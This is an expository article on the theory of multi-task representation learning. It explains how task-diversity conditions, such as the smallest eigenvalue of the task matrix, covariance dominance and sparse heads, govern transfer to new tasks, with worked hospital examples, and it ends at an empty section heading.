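# Task diversity conditions in multi-task representation learning

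## How several tasks are learned through one shared representation

Multi-task representation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which one model learns several prediction tasks together using a shared representation. The representation turns a raw input, such as the thousands of pixel values in an image, into a short list of features. Each task also has its own small function, called the head, which turns the features into an answer. A new task may then be able to reuse the representation and learn only a head, which takes far less data than learning both from scratch.

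The best-known practical example is in computer vision. Practitioners train a neural network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then keep the early layers and retrain only the final ones on a new problem for which they have few images. *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (2025) likens the shared part, often called the trunk, to today's pretrained foundation models. The idea goes back at least to Rich Caruana's 1997 work, and Jonathan Baxter gave the first general theory of it in 2000. "Task diversity" refers to conditions on the training tasks under which the reuse provably works. Stating these conditions requires a model of what the tasks have in common.

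### The model

Ordinary regression starts from pairs (x, y), where x is a list of d numbers and y is a number to predict. In linear regression the prediction is a weighted sum of the d inputs, and the data have to determine d weights. The shared-representation model has T such problems, the source tasks, with n samples each, and one further problem, the target task, with only m samples. In task j the answer is

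y = f_j(h(x)) + noise.

The representation h maps the d input numbers to r features, where r is usually much smaller than d. All tasks share h, and each task j has its own head f_j. The noise has mean zero and does not depend on x.

Suppose x holds 1,000 measurements of a hospital patient, and ten underlying quantities, such as inflammation and kidney function, contain all the information in x about the patient's future. Predicting next year's blood pressure and predicting the length of the hospital stay would then be two tasks that share one representation h and have separate heads.

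*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) treats this model in a general form, where h and the heads may come from almost any class of functions. Most of the sharp results concern the linear case, which was worked out at about the same time in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) and *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2021). In this case, h(x) = Bᵀx for a matrix B with d rows and r columns, and the head of task j is a vector α_j of r weights. Task j is then an ordinary linear regression with weight vector β_j = Bα_j, except that the weight vectors of all the tasks lie in one r-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space.

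Tasks that share a representation h need not be similar in any other way. Two source tasks can share h completely and still have opposite heads, α and −α, so that whatever raises the output of one lowers the output of the other. Some theory makes the stronger assumption that a single classifier is the best one for every task. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) describes the shared representation as the usual relaxation of that assumption.

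### Fitting in two stages

The first stage pools all nT source samples and looks for the representation and the T heads that together give the smallest average loss:

minimize over h, f_1, …, f_T: (1/nT) Σ_j Σ_i ℓ(f_j(h(x_ji)), y_ji).

Here ℓ is the loss, for instance the squared difference between prediction and answer, and (x_ji, y_ji) is sample i of task j. Call the resulting representation ĥ. The second stage throws the source heads away, freezes ĥ, and fits one new head to the target samples:

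minimize over f: (1/m) Σ_i ℓ(f(ĥ(x_0i)), y_0i).

In the linear case this second stage is plain least squares with r unknowns instead of d.

The first-stage samples never include the value of h(x). The learner observes y instead, so it gets information about the features only to the extent that some head's output depends on them. The data also cannot determine h completely, because replacing h with Rh, for any invertible r-by-r matrix R, leaves all predictions unchanged if every head first applies the inverse of R. Individual features therefore cannot be identified, and in the linear case the first stage can recover at most the subspace spanned by the columns of B.

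The first stage is also hard to compute. Because B and the heads multiply each other, the minimization is non-convex, and Tripuraneni and colleagues, in the paper on linear representations, note that such problems are NP-hard in general. Much of the statistical theory assumes that the exact minimum has been found. This assumption is now less of a concern for the linear model. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (Ding, Du and Fang, 2026) proves that a two-phase gradient method with a random start estimates the source weight vectors with average squared error of order dr/(nT), compared with d/n for separate regressions. The shared rate matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The proof needs many samples in every source task, of order dr when the inputs are Gaussian. No comparable result covers deep networks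 in general.

### Excess risk, realizability and complexity

Even someone who knew h and the target head exactly would make errors, because of the noise. Theorists therefore study the excess risk: the expected loss of the learned predictor minus that of the best predictor on the same task. With squared loss it is the average squared gap between the learned function and the true one,

E[(f̂(ĥ(x)) − f_0(h(x)))²],

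where f_0 is the true target head and f̂ the fitted one (Du and colleagues carry an extra factor of ½). The excess risk on the target has two sources. One is that ĥ differs from h, and the other is that m samples give only an estimate of the head. Tripuraneni and colleagues, in the general paper, bound the two separately and add them.

Realizability is the assumption that the true h belongs to the class of representations searched in the first stage, and that the true heads, including the target's, belong to the class of heads. Without it, some error remains no matter how much data is available. The assumption is substantive because it requires the target to depend on x through the same h as the source tasks. Even when it holds, the source data may not be enough to identify h.

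The two 2020–21 lines of work also make different assumptions about inputs. The general theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues assumes that all tasks share one input distribution. In the linear case, Du and colleagues let the distributions differ as long as the source inputs vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary. This input coverage requirement is separate from any condition on the heads.

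Fitting a function takes more data when the search covers a more complex class of functions, because a large class contains many functions that match a small sample by accident. One standard measure of this complexity is Gaussian complexity. It is the correlation between random noise attached to the data points and the function in the class that best matches that noise, averaged over many draws of the noise. For most classes with finitely many parameters, Gaussian complexity on N samples is about √(C/N), where C behaves much like a count of free parameters.

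In the linear case, counting parameters is enough to show the benefit of sharing a representation. A head has r parameters and B has dr, although r² of these are redundant because h can be replaced with Rh, which makes little difference to the count when r is small. Fitting T tasks separately requires estimating Td numbers, while fitting them through a shared representation requires dr + Tr. With d = 1,000, r = 10 and T = 100, the counts are 100,000 and 11,000. Tripuraneni and colleagues obtain the same form for general classes: the complexity of the representation counts once in the source stage and that of a head counts T times, while the target stage counts only one head. The representation's share of the total shrinks as T grows. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) gives a linear example in which the dominant term in the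 total sample count grows with rT and no longer involves d.

### What a good representation saves

Up to constants and the noise scale, the excess risk in linear regression with squared loss is roughly the number of unknown weights divided by the number of samples. For example, a problem might have d = 1,000 inputs, r = 10 features and m = 100 target samples.

| Method on the target task | Unknown weights | Order of the error |
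|---|---|---|
| Learn the task alone | d = 1,000 | d/m = 10 |
| Fit a head on a perfect representation | r = 10 | r/m = 0.1 |

The rate d/m describes regression with more samples than weights, so the value of 10 does not predict the actual error here. With 100 samples and 1,000 weights, least squares leaves at least 900 dimensions of weight vectors that fit the data equally well. If the signal has about the same variance as the noise, an error of 10 would be far worse than always predicting zero. To reduce the error to 0.1 from the target task alone, the learner would need about 10,000 samples instead of 100.

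No real representation is perfect, and the source data have to pay for the imperfection. Du and colleagues prove, for the linear case and under conditions on the source tasks, an excess risk of order

dr/(nT) + r/m.

With 50 source tasks of 20,000 samples each, the first term is 0.01, and the total stays close to the ideal 0.1. Every source sample helps reduce the first term, whichever task it belongs to. Bounds for general losses and nonlinear classes usually take the square root of each term, so r/m = 0.1 becomes about 0.32, but source samples still reduce the first term and target samples the second.

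Sharing a representation also saves data outside linear regression. In *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators*, Chemlal, Germain and colleagues (2026) learn the whole distribution of an outcome rather than one predicted number. In one experiment they trained shared neural features on 750 simulated systems, each a particle moving at random in an energy landscape with three wells, then froze the features and fitted only a small matrix for each of 150 new systems. With 5,000 observations of a new system, the average error was 0.261, against 0.297 for a comparable network trained on that system alone. With 80,000 observations, the errors were 0.075 and 0.115. The relative gain grew with more target data, which one would not expect from counting parameters alone. In separate tests on synthetic distributions, the frozen features did worse for some families when samples were very scarce,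 which Chemlal and colleagues attribute to inverting a matrix that is poorly estimated from few samples. Counting unknowns therefore gives the right order of magnitude for the saving only when the second stage is numerically stable.

### When the source tasks leave a feature unused

Suppose that only two features matter in the hospital example, inflammation and kidney function, so r = 2. If every source task depends on inflammation alone, each source head has the form (a_j, 0).

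The first stage has two slots to fill. One must hold inflammation to keep the source loss low, but the other can hold anything, because the source heads can give it zero weight. With finite data, the minimizer will fill this second slot with whichever combination of measurements best fits the noise. Suppose the target task is to predict the response to a drug that the kidneys clear, and its true head is (0, 1). If neither inflammation nor the content of the second slot is related to kidney function, the best available head is no better than a constant guess, and the excess risk equals the entire variance of the signal.

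More samples from the source tasks, or more source tasks that depend only on inflammation, would leave the second slot just as arbitrary. More target samples would improve the estimate of the head, but its inputs would still not be useful for the target. Testing on held-out source data would not reveal the problem, because the learned representation works well for the source tasks. The learner could unfreeze ĥ and fully retrain it on the target, but it would then be back to estimating 1,000 unknowns from 100 samples.

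The same failure can occur with any number of features. In the linear paper, Tripuraneni and colleagues show that if the source heads span only r − 1 of the r features, the data contain no information about the last column of B, so no algorithm can recover it. In the general paper, they make a similar point about nonlinear representations, where a component that no source task uses is indistinguishable from a spurious one. The transfer bound of Chemlal and colleagues contains a factor that grows without limit as the source tasks' use of some shared direction shrinks to zero.

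### Span, rank and eigenvalues

The source heads α_1, …, α_T form the rows of the task matrix A, which has T rows and r columns. The span of the heads is the set of all their weighted sums. The rank of A is the number of independent directions in that span, and it describes how completely the source heads use the features. The rank cannot exceed r, and when it equals r, every possible target head is a weighted sum of source heads. In the hospital example, the heads (a_j, 0) span a line, so the rank is 1, and the target head (0, 1) lies off that line.

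The rank counts every direction that the source tasks' heads span, even one they barely use. Suppose that half the source tasks have the head (1, 0.1) and the other half (1, −0.1), where the first weight is on inflammation and the second on kidney function. The rank is now 2. But if both features have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, kidney function adds only 0.01 to the variance of each answer, while inflammation adds 1, and a moderate amount of noise will obscure the effect of kidney function.

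The eigenvalues of the r-by-r matrix AᵀA/T measure how strongly the source tasks use different directions in feature space. For a direction given by a vector v of length 1, this strength is the average of the squared overlap (α_j·v)² over the source tasks. For the heads just given, the average is 1 along the first feature and 0.01 along the second. The eigenvalues are the averages along r particular perpendicular directions, including the ones that the source tasks use most and least. The rank is the number of eigenvalues above zero, and the smallest eigenvalue is the average along the least-used direction.

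Du and colleagues ask what connections between tasks let a learner use all of the source data. Older theoretical work connected the tasks by assuming that source and target tasks are random draws from one distribution. The two-feature example shows that sharing h is not enough, however many samples there are, so the drop from 10 to 0.1 also requires some condition on the source tasks.

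## Bounds for tasks drawn at random from one distribution

The older theory places no condition on the heads of the source tasks. It assumes that all tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, a setting theorists call learning to learn. A feature that future tasks often need will therefore probably be needed by some source tasks too. The resulting bounds limit how much worse a learner does, on average over future tasks, because it has seen only T source tasks.

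### Baxter's environment of tasks

Baxter, in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), calls the distribution over tasks an environment. One of his examples is handwriting recognition, where each task is to tell one character, such as "A", from all others. Preprocessing that removes small rotations and shifts of the image helps with all of these tasks. Someone who trained on the "A" task alone would have little reason to choose this preprocessing, because the ideal restriction of the hypothesis space for a single task leaves only the solution, and finding that restriction is the same problem as solving the task.

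The learner first draws T tasks from the environment and then n samples from each. Baxter's general theorem covers any family of sets of candidate predictors. With a shared representation, each h defines one such set, namely f(h(x)) for every head f in the class. He scores a representation by

er(h) = average over tasks in the environment of min_f (expected loss of f(h(x)) on that task),

with losses between 0 and 1. Because the minimum runs over heads, a low score means that good heads exist for most tasks. How many target samples it takes to find one is a separate calculation. Baxter does not assume realizability: if no single h suits every task, his bounds still hold, but even the best score is then well above zero. In *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, an overview that he posted online in 2020, he adds that such models are about supervised learning and have little to say about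 reinforcement learning.

### How many tasks and how many samples

Baxter measures complexity by covering numbers. The covering number of a class at scale ε is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within ε of one of them. For a class with p bounded parameters, its logarithm is typically about p log(1/ε), so it again behaves like a parameter count. Let C_H be the covering number of the representations and C_F that of the heads. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score of every h exceeds its average training loss by at most ε if, up to constants,

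T ≥ (1/ε²) (log C_H + log(1/δ)),

n ≥ (1/ε²) (log C_F + (log C_H + log(1/δ))/T).

The condition on n divides the samples needed to learn the representation among the tasks, but each task still needs all the samples required to learn its own head. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure*, which later covers tasks that arrive one at a time, restates this part of Baxter's result. Multiplying its per-task sample size by T gives a total of order (log C_H + T log C_F + log(1/δ))/ε², which generalizes the count dr + Tr from the linear case.

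The condition on T matters only when the learner must perform well on new tasks, not just on the T tasks it already has. In that case, it must train on enough tasks to learn what the environment is like, and no number of samples from a few tasks can make up for having too few tasks.

For a neural network with W weights in its feature layers and r features, Baxter's conditions at a fixed accuracy require about W tasks and about r + W/T samples per task, where T is the number of tasks. With W = 10,000 and r = 10, the samples per task fall from about 110 with 100 tasks to about 11 with 10,000 tasks. Once the features are learned and fixed, a new task needs about r samples. For networks of threshold units, which output only 1 or −1, Baxter proves a lower bound on the samples per task that matches this requirement up to a logarithmic factor.

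Baxter could not prove a matching lower bound on the number of tasks, and the upper bound appears to be very loose. With its explicit constants, his theorem requires roughly 500 million tasks, times a logarithmic factor, for this network at ε = 0.1. But in an experiment with Peter Bartlett, features trained on 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify some 2,600 characters that the network had not seen, even though the features contained several hundred thousand parameters. Baxter suggests that the bound may be loose because the condition on T does not depend on the size of the class of heads.

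Baxter's guarantee for a new task is an average over the environment, and he notes that it does not rule out very bad performance on some tasks. But it does limit how common such tasks can be. By Markov's inequality, the probability of drawing a task on which even the best head has loss γ or more is at most er(h)/γ. If er(h) is 0.02, for example, at most a tenth of tasks can have a best loss of 0.2 or more. The inequality does not identify those tasks, and the target may be one of them.

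### Why more samples per task stop helping

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2016), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, sharpened these bounds by using Gaussian complexity instead of covering numbers, which removed logarithmic factors and the dependence on input dimension from the general bound. They analyse the two-stage procedure itself, including the error from fitting the new head to a finite sample. Their excess risk on a new task, averaged over the environment, is typically of order

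1/√T + 1/√m.

They take the target sample to be the same size as each source sample, so their formula uses n in place of m. Du and colleagues point out that the approach does not give a better bound when the source samples are larger.

The number n cancels out of the 1/√T term when the Gaussian complexity of the representations is normalized. Before normalization, this complexity is a sum over the nT source points and is about √(C·nT), where C is again roughly a parameter count. Maurer and colleagues divide it by nT if the learner returns to the same T tasks, which gives √(C/(nT)), and by T√n for a new task, which gives √(C/T). Ignoring C, 100 tasks with 10,000 samples each give 0.001 for the old tasks and 0.1 for a new one.

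The divisor is different because the source data contain only T draws from the environment. For a given h, each source task supplies one number, the smallest training loss that any head achieves on it, and the average of these T numbers estimates the average over all tasks in the environment. A larger n makes each number more accurate for its own task, but the estimate is still an average of T independent draws, so its random error shrinks like 1/√T.

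Maurer and colleagues illustrate the point with an extreme environment in which every task consists of a single pair (x, y). All n samples from a task are then identical, so n is irrelevant and the problem becomes ordinary learning from T samples. This is easiest to see when the class of heads contains only one function, because h alone must then account for y. Du and colleagues cite this example as showing that an error of order 1/√T is unavoidable if the only assumption is that tasks are drawn at random. Maurer and colleagues present it as a remark on their upper bound and state no lower bound.

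The same limit appears in the hospital example, where all tasks share their inputs. Suppose the representation has room for only one feature, and 55% of tasks in the environment depend on inflammation alone while 45% depend on kidney function alone. Both features have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Keeping inflammation is the better choice and leaves an average error of 0.45. A learner with unlimited samples from each of 100 tasks can tell exactly which feature each task uses, but it can only estimate which feature is more common from the counts in its sample. About 13% of the time, most of the sampled tasks will be kidney tasks, and the learner will keep the wrong feature, which raises the average error by 0.1. For any larger number of tasks T, a smaller imbalance of about 1/√T is still too small for T draws to reveal reliably, and the expected extra error is then also of order 1/√T.

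Maurer and colleagues also worked out when sharing beats learning each task separately. Their test case is binary classification without noise, where a plane through the origin separates the two classes and the vectors that define the planes all lie in one r-dimensional subspace. With d = 1,000 and n = 100 samples per task, a lower bound from earlier work by Maurer and Pontil implies that, with 95% probability, separate learning misclassifies at least 28% of inputs, compared with 50% for guessing. The bound applies to every method that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. To guarantee that the shared method does better, their theory requires many more than r²d tasks, which is 100,000 here if r = 10, and n much larger than r.

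In simulations, the benefit appeared at far smaller sizes. Maurer and colleagues used d = 50, r of 2 or 5, and at most 150 tasks of at most 150 samples, and tested the learned representation on 50 new tasks. The region where sharing did better had the shape the theory predicted, although their theoretical diagram covered up to 10¹¹ tasks. With many tasks, the learned subspace was close to the true one even when each task had few samples. However, they drew the heads uniformly from all directions in feature space, so a large set of tasks was almost certain to use every feature.

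### When a rare task needs its own feature

The one-feature example violates realizability because no single feature can serve both kinds of task. The limit is lower when realizability holds. Baxter's 1/ε² becomes 1/ε when the training loss is always zero. This case is narrower than realizability as defined earlier because it excludes noise. In this case, the error from seeing only T tasks is of order 1/T, up to logarithms, instead of 1/√T, but it still does not shrink as n grows.

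For example, suppose again that the representation has room for both features, and that a task drawn from the environment depends on kidney function with probability 1/T and otherwise on inflammation alone. The probability that T draws include no kidney task is (1 − 1/T)^T, which is about 0.37 when T is large. If no kidney task is drawn, the second learned feature is arbitrary, as it was when no source task used kidney function, and the excess risk on a kidney task is about 1, the full variance of its signal.

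With T = 100, a learner whose source tasks include no kidney tasks thus has an average error of about 0.01 over future tasks, because its error is near 0 on 99% of them and near 1 on the rest. Averaging over the random draw of source tasks as well gives about 0.0037, or 0.37/T. Unlimited samples from each of the 100 source tasks would not change either figure.

The 1/T limit depends on the rare task in this example becoming rarer as T grows. In a fixed environment where 1% of tasks need kidney function, the probability that 1,000 draws include none of them is only about 0.00004. The 1/T limit therefore describes the hardest environment for each T, and a learner who keeps drawing tasks from one environment with a few kinds of task will do much better.

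### Average guarantees and guarantees for every task

An average guarantee suits a learner who will face many future tasks from the same environment and can accept a bad result on a few. It requires no knowledge of the heads, including whether they span the feature space. If the source tasks miss a direction, new tasks probably rarely depend on it, and the average already includes the resulting errors. The bounds of Baxter and of Maurer and colleagues also hold without realizability.

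The guarantee is much weaker for one particular target. If a hospital knows that its next task is to predict the response to a drug that the kidneys clear, the error on that task can still be much larger than the average error of 0.01. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a target from a different environment, such as a hospital whose patients mostly have kidney disease, because tasks occur there with different frequencies.

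Task diversity replaces the assumption about how often tasks occur with one about the source heads. If the source heads span all r features, a representation that fits every source task exactly must also contain the information that any other head on the same h uses, however rarely that head occurs. The guarantee then holds for every task in a stated class, even if the target does not come from the distribution that produced the source tasks. The target must still share h with the source tasks, so the guarantee now depends heavily on realizability.

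Diversity also makes the samples within each task useful again. Suppose the 100 draws do include one kidney task. The source heads then span both features, so as n grows the learner can recover both and drive the error on either kind of task towards zero. Du and colleagues obtained their rate, in which all nT source samples count, by replacing the assumption of random source tasks with conditions on inputs and heads. Their result is still partly an average, because they assume that the target head is random and that its distribution does not favour a few directions.

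Du and colleagues note that heads drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution satisfy their diversity condition with high probability if the distribution has a similar spread in every direction. In the hospital environment, the spread is very uneven. Even when one of the 100 source tasks depends on kidney function, the eigenvalues of AᵀA/T are 0.99 and 0.01, and only n of the 100n samples carry information about that feature.

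## The smallest eigenvalue as a measure of diversity

In the linear case, the usual measure of task diversity is the diversity level ν, which is the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA/T:

ν = minimum over directions v of length 1 of (1/T) Σ_j (α_j·v)².

The smallest eigenvalue is zero exactly when the source heads fail to span the feature space. When it is positive, it limits how much larger the error on a new task can be than the error on the source tasks.

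### Two versions of the condition

Tripuraneni and colleagues, in the paper on linear representations, assume that ν is positive and that the lengths of all heads lie between two fixed constants. Without the condition on lengths, ν would depend on scale as well as diversity, since doubling every head multiplies ν by four without changing the directions. They also use two measures that do not depend on scale. The condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA/T divided by the smallest, and κ̄ is the average eigenvalue divided by the smallest. Both equal 1 when the source tasks use all directions equally, and both grow without limit as ν approaches zero.

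Du and colleagues also fix the lengths, but they require ν to be at least a constant divided by r. The largest possible ν for heads of length 1 is 1/r, so the source tasks must bring ν within a constant factor of its maximum. They call this equivalent to a bounded ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of the task matrix, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA. A bounded ratio does imply their condition, but the converse fails when r is large. With r = 10, for example, one eigenvalue of AᵀA/T could be 0.55 and the other nine 0.05. Then ν is half its maximum, but the largest eigenvalue is 11 times the smallest. The same construction gives an eigenvalue ratio of r + 1 for any r.

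If source tasks have different numbers of samples, each head should be weighted by its task's share of the samples. Tripuraneni and colleagues state one of their results in this form. If half of the hospital's source tasks depend on kidney function alone and the rest on inflammation alone, but the kidney tasks supply 2% of the samples, the weighted ν is 0.02 instead of 0.5.

### Why the smallest eigenvalue appears

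The derivation is short if the inputs are isotropic, meaning they have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. The average squared difference between the predictions of two linear models then equals the squared distance between their weight vectors.

Let the columns of B, and those of the learned matrix B̂, be perpendicular and of length 1. This loses no generality, because the heads can absorb the change. Let P⊥ be the matrix that removes from a vector the part inside the learned subspace and keeps the rest. The true weight vector of task j is Bα_j, and a head on the learned features can reproduce only the part of it inside the learned subspace. The smallest possible excess risk on task j is therefore ‖P⊥Bα_j‖². Averaged over the source tasks, this is

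source error = (1/T) Σ_j α_jᵀBᵀP⊥Bα_j = tr(BᵀP⊥B · AᵀA/T),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Every eigenvalue of AᵀA/T is at least ν, so putting ν times the identity matrix in its place can only lower the trace:

source error ≥ ν tr(BᵀP⊥B) ≥ ν‖P⊥B‖².

The number ‖P⊥B‖ is the sine of the largest angle between the true subspace and the learned one, which is also how Tripuraneni and colleagues measure the quality of a learned representation. For a target task with head α_0,

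target error = ‖P⊥Bα_0‖² ≤ ‖α_0‖²‖P⊥B‖².

Combining the two inequalities gives

target error ≤ (‖α_0‖²/ν) × source error.

The source error in this bound is computed with the best possible heads. Heads fitted to finite samples do no better, so the bound also holds with the trained model's actual excess risk as the source error. The target error is the excess risk that more target samples cannot remove, and estimating the new head adds the usual r/m term.

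No constant smaller than 1/ν works for every target, because the two sides are equal when the learned subspace misses only the least-used direction and the target head points along it. This case is fairly realistic because the source loss penalizes errors along that direction least, so errors from finite data tend to collect there. Tripuraneni and colleagues need diversity at the same step of their proof for gradient-type methods. They show that the fitted weight vectors of the source tasks are accurate on average, then use ν to conclude that the subspace is accurate too. They also prove that, for some sets of heads, every method's error in the subspace grows as ν shrinks.

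### Three sets of source tasks

In the hospital example with r = 2, suppose the learned representation contains inflammation exactly, but its second direction is off by an angle φ. That direction is cos φ times the true direction for kidney function plus sin φ times a direction unrelated to either feature. The target task depends on kidney function alone, so its head is (0, 1).

The part of the kidney direction outside the learned subspace has length sin φ, so the target error is sin²φ. This is also the fraction of the target's signal that the model misses, because the signal has variance 1. A source task with head (a, b) has error b² sin²φ. The table compares three sets of source tasks, all with heads of length 1.

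| Source heads | ν | Source error | Target error | Largest target error if source error is at most 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 sin²φ | sin²φ | 0.002 |
| Half (0.995, 0.1), half (0.995, −0.1) | 0.01 | 0.01 sin²φ | sin²φ | 0.1 |
| All (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | sin²φ | 1 |

A source error of 0.001 limits φ to about 2.6 degrees when half the heads lie along each axis, and to about 18 degrees when the heads are (0.995, ±0.1). When all heads are (1, 0), φ can be anything up to 90 degrees.

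With the heads (0.995, ±0.1), a model that left out kidney function would still explain 99% of the signal in every source task, although the missing 1% would become detectable with enough source data.

Very different sets of tasks can have the same ν. The earlier set of 99 inflammation tasks and one kidney task has ν = 0.01, as do the heads (0.995, ±0.1), so the bound is the same for both. In the first set, the error on the kidney task is sin²φ, so checking each source task separately could show that the model does badly on that task. With the heads (0.995, ±0.1), the error is 0.01 sin²φ on every task, so checking each one separately gives no more information than the average.

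### How large the diversity level can be

The eigenvalues of AᵀA/T sum to the average squared length of the heads. If all heads have length 1, the r eigenvalues sum to 1, so the smallest is at most their average, 1/r. It equals 1/r only when all the eigenvalues are equal, for example when the heads are divided evenly among r perpendicular directions.

Even with ideal source tasks, the error on the worst target can therefore be r times the source error. With r = 10, each direction receives a tenth of the source heads' squared weight on average, so an error confined to one direction adds only a tenth of its size to the source error, but its full size to the error on a target that depends on that direction alone.

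T heads span at most T directions, so ν is zero whenever T is smaller than r. Having r or more tasks does not guarantee that ν is positive, since a thousand tasks that depend on inflammation alone still have ν = 0. Even when the heads point in random directions, ν comes close to its maximum only if T is well above r. By a standard result on random matrices, Gaussian heads with an average squared length of 1 have ν close to (1 − √(r/T))²/r when r is large and T is at least r. This is nearly zero for T = r, about 0.09/r for T = 2r, 0.25/r for T = 4r and 0.81/r for T = 100r.

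Du and colleagues point out that their results also apply to a single classification problem with many classes, such as ImageNet, if the classes' heads satisfy a similar diversity condition.

### Random targets and worst-case targets

The random target head in the main linear theorem of Du and colleagues must have an average squared weight of at most C/r in every direction, for some constant C. A head of length 1 that is equally likely to point in any direction satisfies this with C = 1. The trace argument then gives

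average target error ≤ (C/(rν)) × source error.

If ν is at least a constant divided by r, the factor in front of the source error no longer depends on r. Suppose r = 10 and the learned subspace misses one direction by an angle φ. The error on the worst target is then sin²φ. A random target has, on average, a tenth of its squared weight in that direction, so its average error is sin²φ/10. Du and colleagues find that their bound becomes at most r times larger without the assumption that the target is random.

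Assuming a random target instead of the worst case helps much less if the source tasks barely cover one direction. For the heads (0.995, ±0.1), the factor falls only from 100 to 50.

If the target head is random and has the same average squared weight in every direction as the source heads, the average target error equals the source error, even when ν = 0. This is because directions with little weight in the source heads have equally little weight, on average, in the target head. Du and colleagues use this in a separate theorem for representations with no fixed limit on their dimension. They draw the target's weight vector from a Gaussian distribution that matches the source weight vectors in this way, so they need no lower bound on an eigenvalue. For a similar reason, the learning-to-learn bounds need no diversity condition.

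### Diverse heads and varied inputs

The derivation of the factor 1/ν assumed that all tasks have the same isotropic inputs, as Tripuraneni and colleagues do. Du and colleagues replace this assumption with a condition they call covariance dominance. If Σ_j is the covariance matrix of the inputs in source task j and Σ_0 that of the target inputs, the condition is

Σ_j ⪰ cΣ_0 for every source task j,

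for some c > 0. It means that in every direction of the input space, the source inputs have at least c times the variance of the target inputs. An error in the learned weights then costs at most 1/c times as much on the target inputs as on the source inputs, and the trace argument gives

target error ≤ (‖α_0‖²/(cν)) × source error.

The source term in the bound of Du and colleagues also grows in proportion to 1/c.

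Covariance dominance can fail even if the heads are very diverse. Suppose kidney function is a weighted sum of several laboratory measurements. One of them has variance 1 among the target patients but only 0.01 among the source patients, because the source hospitals admitted only people with nearly normal values. If the inputs are otherwise the same, c is 0.01. Even if half the source tasks depend on kidney function alone and ν is 0.5, the bound allows the target error to be 200 times the source error. The source data barely constrain the weight of that measurement in B, and new tasks on the same patients would help little. Conversely, the source patients may vary in every way the target patients do, so that c = 1, while every source head is (1, 0). More varied patients would not help then, because no source task depends on kidney function.

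Du and colleagues remark that covariance dominance need only hold for a constant fraction of the source tasks. But in the trace argument, only the tasks for which it holds limit the target error, so the heads of those tasks would have to be diverse on their own. For example, it would not be enough for the condition to hold for all the inflammation tasks and none of the kidney tasks.

Chemlal and colleagues carry both conditions over to their models of whole distributions. These models share one set of features for the inputs and another for the outputs, and the head of task j is a matrix M_j that links them. Diversity therefore requires two eigenvalues to be positive. For the input features, the relevant number is the smallest eigenvalue of

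(1/T) Σ_j M_jG_jM_jᵀ,

where G_j is the covariance matrix of the output features in task j. If each M_j is a single column α_j and G_j is 1, this is the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA/T. Chemlal and colleagues bound the error on a new task by the average source error times a sum of two terms, one for each set of features. Each term has the form βσ/λ. Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue for that set of features, σ measures the size of the new task's head, as ‖α_0‖² does in the linear case, and β measures coverage.

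The coverage factor β is the largest ratio between the probability density of the target data and that of any source task. It has the same role as 1/c but is more demanding, because it compares the distributions at every point and not just their variances. With nonlinear features, an error that is small on the source inputs could be large on the target inputs even if the variances matched. But the requirement on the number of tasks is weaker than in the linear case, because a matrix head can use many features at once. A single source task can make both eigenvalues positive if its head is invertible and its features vary in every direction.

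### Recovering the subspace but not its axes

If ν is positive and the source error is zero, then ‖P⊥B‖ = 0, so the learned subspace is the true one. No condition on ν can identify the individual features, because rotating the features and heads together leaves every eigenvalue of AᵀA/T unchanged.

Applying an invertible linear map to the features makes no difference to the second stage if it uses ordinary least squares. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves that maximum-likelihood heads give the same predictions on any two representations that differ by such a map. The axes do matter for interpreting the features, and for learning from few samples when the target depends on only a few features. In a simulation, Lachapelle and colleagues compared representations with true and mixed axes, fitting the head with either lasso regression,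 which sets many weights to exactly zero, or ridge regression, which only shrinks them. When the target used 5% of the features and samples were very scarce, lasso on the true axes predicted best. With many samples, all the methods did about equally well.

Lachapelle and colleagues also prove that source tasks can determine the axes if their heads are sparse, meaning that each task uses only some of the features. Their goal is a disentangled representation, in which every learned feature is a constant multiple of one true feature. Having r linearly independent heads, which corresponds to full rank, lets them recover the features only up to an invertible linear map. To find the axes, the learner searches for a representation that fits every task with heads that use no more features than the true ones. The result is disentangled under two further conditions on the tasks:

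- For every feature, the tasks that do not use it must between them use all the others.
- Among tasks that use the same set of features, the heads must vary enough that no fixed direction is perpendicular to a positive fraction of them.

With r = 2, some tasks must depend on inflammation alone and others on kidney function alone. Source heads divided evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy both conditions. Rotating the features by 45 degrees would turn these heads into (0.71, ±0.71), up to sign. Every task would then use two features instead of one, so the learner can reject the rotation.

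The heads (0.995, ±0.1) have full rank but violate both conditions. A learner that used as few features as possible would even choose the wrong axes. Its two features could be 0.995 times inflammation plus 0.1 times kidney function, and 0.995 times inflammation minus 0.1 times kidney function. Each task would then use only one feature, although neither feature is inflammation or kidney function.

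The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks and a learner that knows how many features each task uses, or at least the average. In practice, Lachapelle and colleagues used a lasso penalty on the heads instead. They tested it on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images with known properties such as colour and size, where each task was to predict a random sparse combination of these properties. They compared it with a ridge penalty, both alone and followed by independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which the features are statistically independent.

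All three methods recovered the features up to a linear map, except when the penalty was very large. With a suitable penalty, the individual features learned by the lasso method matched the true ones as well as those from the alternatives or better in every setting. The lasso method also kept working when the true features were strongly correlated, while independent component analysis did much worse because its assumption of independence was false. Choosing the strength of the lasso penalty is still hard when the true features are unknown, because prediction error on held-out data does not measure how well the individual learned features match them.

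## How many samples and tasks the linear case needs

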